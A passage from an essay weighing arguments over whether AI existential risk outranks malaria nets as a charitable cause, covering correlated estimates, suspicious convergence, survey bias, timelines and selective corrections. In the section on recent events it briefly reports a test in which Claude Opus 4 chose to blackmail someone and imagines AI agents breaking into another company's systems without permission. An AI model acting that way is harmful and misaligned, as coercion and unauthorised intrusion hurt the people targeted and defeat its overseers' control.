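Cluster thinking is a serious objection to letting the figure of 10^16 future people settle the ranking. But it doesn't permanently favour malaria nets, because the perspectives it weighs can change. Karnofsky himself at first dismissed some concerns about catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later decided that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised. Expert opinion on AI has also moved. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a May 2023 statement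 in which many leading AI scientists called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. A cluster thinker should count that as a reason to prioritise AI risk, though the signatories didn't rank AI above the other two dangers.

### "Many independent methods agree"

Agreement between methods can be very strong evidence. Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* discusses the physicist Jean Perrin, who argued for the existence of atoms on the grounds that thirteen different procedures gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. Thirteen unrelated errors would have been extremely unlikely to produce the same figure.

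People who rank AI first can also point to several methods, including surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and models that divide the danger into steps, but these methods produce different estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks it is effectively zero. Defenders of the ranking can only claim that most estimates are high enough to keep AI first.

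The methods also share sources. Froolow's survey used Carlsmith's steps, and the people who answer such surveys read many of the same essays. If *n* estimates are equally noisy and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

> *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Thirteen estimates with a correlation of 0.5 between them provide less information than two independent estimates would. Adding more estimates with the same correlation never provides more information than two independent ones.

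Owen Cotton-Barratt warned in a comment on Karnofsky's post that it is sensible to look for a mistake when two models disagree, but their later agreement is weak evidence if the analyst adjusted them until they agreed. The assumption that $100 million removes a thousandth of the risk is especially easy to adjust this way because no data constrain it.

### Why should one cause win under every set of values?

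Some people claim a different kind of agreement, that AI comes first whether a donor cares about future generations, people alive now or animals. Gregory Lewis, who made the estimate for living people discussed earlier, calls claims like this "surprising and suspicious convergence".

In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. What is good for the arts may well be good for welfare, but the best option for one purpose is rarely the best for another. Some options do better on one measure by doing worse on the other, and even without such trade-offs, another option will usually do slightly better on the second measure by chance. If the standards were unrelated, the chance that the same one of ten causes came first on two of them would be one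 in ten, and on three, one in a hundred. Bias is more common than such coincidences, so Eleanor has reason to suspect it.

Lewis aimed this mainly at people who don't rank AI first. His examples include donors who accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly but still conclude that global poverty or animal charities are the best way to help it. He couldn't think of good examples among supporters of far-future causes, and said the reason was probably his own bias or the kind of people obscure causes attract.

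The best defense of AI risk's top ranking is that the two standards, helping living people and helping future generations, are closely related here. An event that killed everyone would be terrible for both groups, just as an asteroid heading for Earth would be a top priority by both standards. It is also less surprising for one cause to rank first by both when there are few options or when a few are far better than the rest. And "AI risk" is a broad category, so it can include both the project that is best for living people and a different one that is best for the far future.

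One test of this is whether a donor's grants change when their moral views do. On Bostrom's assumptions, for example, a donor who stops counting future generations should reconsider any grant to a campaign for slowing AI down. If the donor keeps exactly the same grants and changes only the reasons for them, Lewis's suspicion applies.

AI risk also doesn't rank first under every set of values. When Rethink Priorities counted only the next few generations and gave hens its usual weight, cage-free campaigns did more good than every existential risk project it thought possible. The objection therefore works against someone who says AI risk ranks first whatever a donor values, but not against someone who accepts those exceptions. A biased argument can also still be right. Lewis says it would be a fallacy to reject Oliver's conclusion merely because he loves opera.

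### People who already favour the conclusion

Bias could also enter before anyone compares causes, through who makes the estimates. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is a first-person account by someone trained in mathematics and computer science. The writer already had well-paid, enjoyable and respected work, and says they lacked only cosmic significance. They could have gained it by working to prevent a threat to the whole universe's future that only people with their skills could stop.

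Surveys of experts can overstate concern about AI if people who worry about it are more likely to respond. A commenter in the discussion *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* puts the response rate for AI Impacts' survey at about 17%, and compares quoting its results without caveats to surveying specialists in the philosophy of religion and announcing that most philosophers believe in God.

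The effect of selective answering may be fairly small. Suppose half of AI researchers think the risk is 30% and half think it is 2%, so the true average is 16%. If the worried half are twice as likely to respond, the survey average will be about 21%. That would raise AI's margin over the health charity from 66 to 85. Selection into the profession could matter more, and it could lower the estimate instead, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it.

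Researchers can also build their own view into a study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines what drives disagreement about AI risk, but it compares scepticism about AI risk with scepticism about climate science. This comparison treats the sceptics' views as the ones that need explaining. A study designed by sceptics might ask why anyone believes AI is dangerous.

Donors have reason to value estimates from people who would have been happy with either result, and to ask whether reviewers looked as hard for errors that favour AI risk as for errors that count against it. They can't derive a correction factor from these arguments, however.

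### "Recent events should raise the estimate"

One argument is that older estimates of AI risk are too low, because dangerous behaviour and rapid progress are more likely in worlds heading for catastrophe, and both have occurred in recent years.

The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 happened in a test, so it is evidence that a model can choose to harm someone, but not that it could do lasting damage in the real world. An incident outside a test would be stronger evidence. If hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems without permission, we would learn that agents can work together against a real target and that their developer had failed to contain them. We still wouldn't know whether they wanted power or could keep it once people tried to stop them.

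Rapid progress in AI is just as hard to interpret. If the best score on a difficult set of puzzles rose from almost nothing to 60% within six months, it would be harder to argue that dangerous systems are many decades away. But a puzzle score doesn't measure what a system would do with its abilities.

How much a donor should raise the estimate after such events depends on how much more likely the events are in a dangerous world than in a safe one. If they are twice as likely, the odds of catastrophe double. A 10% risk then becomes about 18%, and AI's margin over the health charity rises from 41 to about 75. At the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, doubling the odds raises the margin from about 1.6 to 3.1.

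But the right ratio could be close to one, because even in a safe world developers would probably discover some frightening failures while the damage was still limited, and fix them. Someone whose 10% estimate already assumed that AI agents would misbehave in this way should hardly change it, while someone who thought such behaviour impossible should change their estimate a lot. Incidents also attract money, and if returns are logarithmic, doubling spending on safety would roughly cancel the increase in AI's margin from doubling the odds.

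### "There is no time for anything else to matter"

If powerful AI arrives within a few years, perhaps it makes other work pointless. In 2025 Rethink Priorities set out this argument in three steps and replied to it:

1. AI will determine how valuable the future is, and other causes will have little effect of their own.
2. The only effective thing to do is therefore to make the arrival of powerful AI go well.
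3. Only direct work on AI can do that.

People give different arguments for the first step. Optimists say that aligned AI will cure malaria and replace factory farming. Pessimists say that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else will matter. Others expect AI to change the world so much that donors should save their money until they can see what is needed.

Rethink Priorities answered the optimists by pointing out that a solution can be invented and still not be used. Excellent HIV treatments already exist, for example, but it says political and cultural changes in the United States have taken away the money and infrastructure for delivering them. AI could also make factory farming cheaper and therefore larger. In response to the pessimists, it noted that work on health and animals keeps most of its value if there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the baseline, a 10% chance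 that everyone dies soon would raise AI's margin over the health charity only from 41 to about 46.

Rethink Priorities also doubted that anyone can predict such changes well. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened. If AI will make the future that unpredictable, today's AI safety projects may become obsolete too.

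Rethink Priorities disputed the third step, arguing that other work can also help AI go well. Disease surveillance and better cooperation between countries would be useful in an AI crisis. Clatterbuck added in the comments that restricting sales of ingredients for biological weapons becomes more valuable if AI gives more people the knowledge to make such weapons.

A reader pointed out a gap in this reply. Most people who put AI first think other causes are less important, not useless, but Rethink Priorities had chosen to examine the stronger claim that they are useless. Clatterbuck agreed that hers wasn't the only important question, but doubted that AI always outweighs other work. Another commenter suggested that AI might reduce the value of other causes by 50% to 90%, which would raise AI's margin over the health charity to a factor of between 82 and 410. Clatterbuck rejected any single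 discount, since AI can also make a problem worse and so increase the value of working on it.

A third reader pointed out that insecticide-treated nets last only about three years, so they would provide most of their protection before AI changed much, unless that change came very soon. In the discussion *Broad timelines*, a commenter who expects fast progress gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Even on those estimates, which the commenter admits are not a consensus, a net handed out today would probably protect a family for most of its useful life.

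Short timelines can also make AI work less effective. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a future in which AI soon automates its own research, and people working on AI safety have plenty of money but probably can't use most of it well in time. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* notes that someone who is at least 99% sure of doom might reasonably give to charities that help people now, because there would be no long future to protect. But if $100 million removed a thousandth of a 99% risk, AI work would beat the health charity by a factor of about 400. The health charity would win only if the donor thought the risk was almost impossible to reduce.

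### Choosing the corrections

Anyone who wants a particular result can get it, without saying anything false, by choosing which corrections to make. Suppose there are twelve equally reasonable adjustments, six of which halve AI's margin over the health charity and six of which double it. Someone who makes all twelve still gets 41. A critic who makes only the six that halve it gets 0.64, which puts AI behind the charity, and a defender who makes only the six that double it gets about 2,600.

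In practice, the selective use of corrections is usually less obvious. A critic may replace the 10% risk estimate with the superforecasters' median and count companies' safety budgets, but forget that a catastrophe would also cut short the lives that malaria nets save. A defender may test several corrections one at a time and report that AI still ranks first after each, but never combine them. People also tend to stop looking for corrections once they get the answer they expected. The list of corrections examined here is biased against AI, because people chose most of them as objections to its high rank.

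A fair test would therefore settle these points before anyone calculates a result:

- which rival AI faces, and whether future people and animals count
- the starting estimate, its date, and the doubts it already includes
- every correction and its strength, with as serious a search for ones that raise AI's score as for ones that lower it
- how each correction applies to the rival, with a reason for any exemption
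- whether the result is a mean or a median
- how small AI's margin must be before the testers say it has lost first place

It would help if a critic and a defender of the ranking wrote the list together, since each would notice what the other left out. They would also have to agree to publish the result whichever cause came first.
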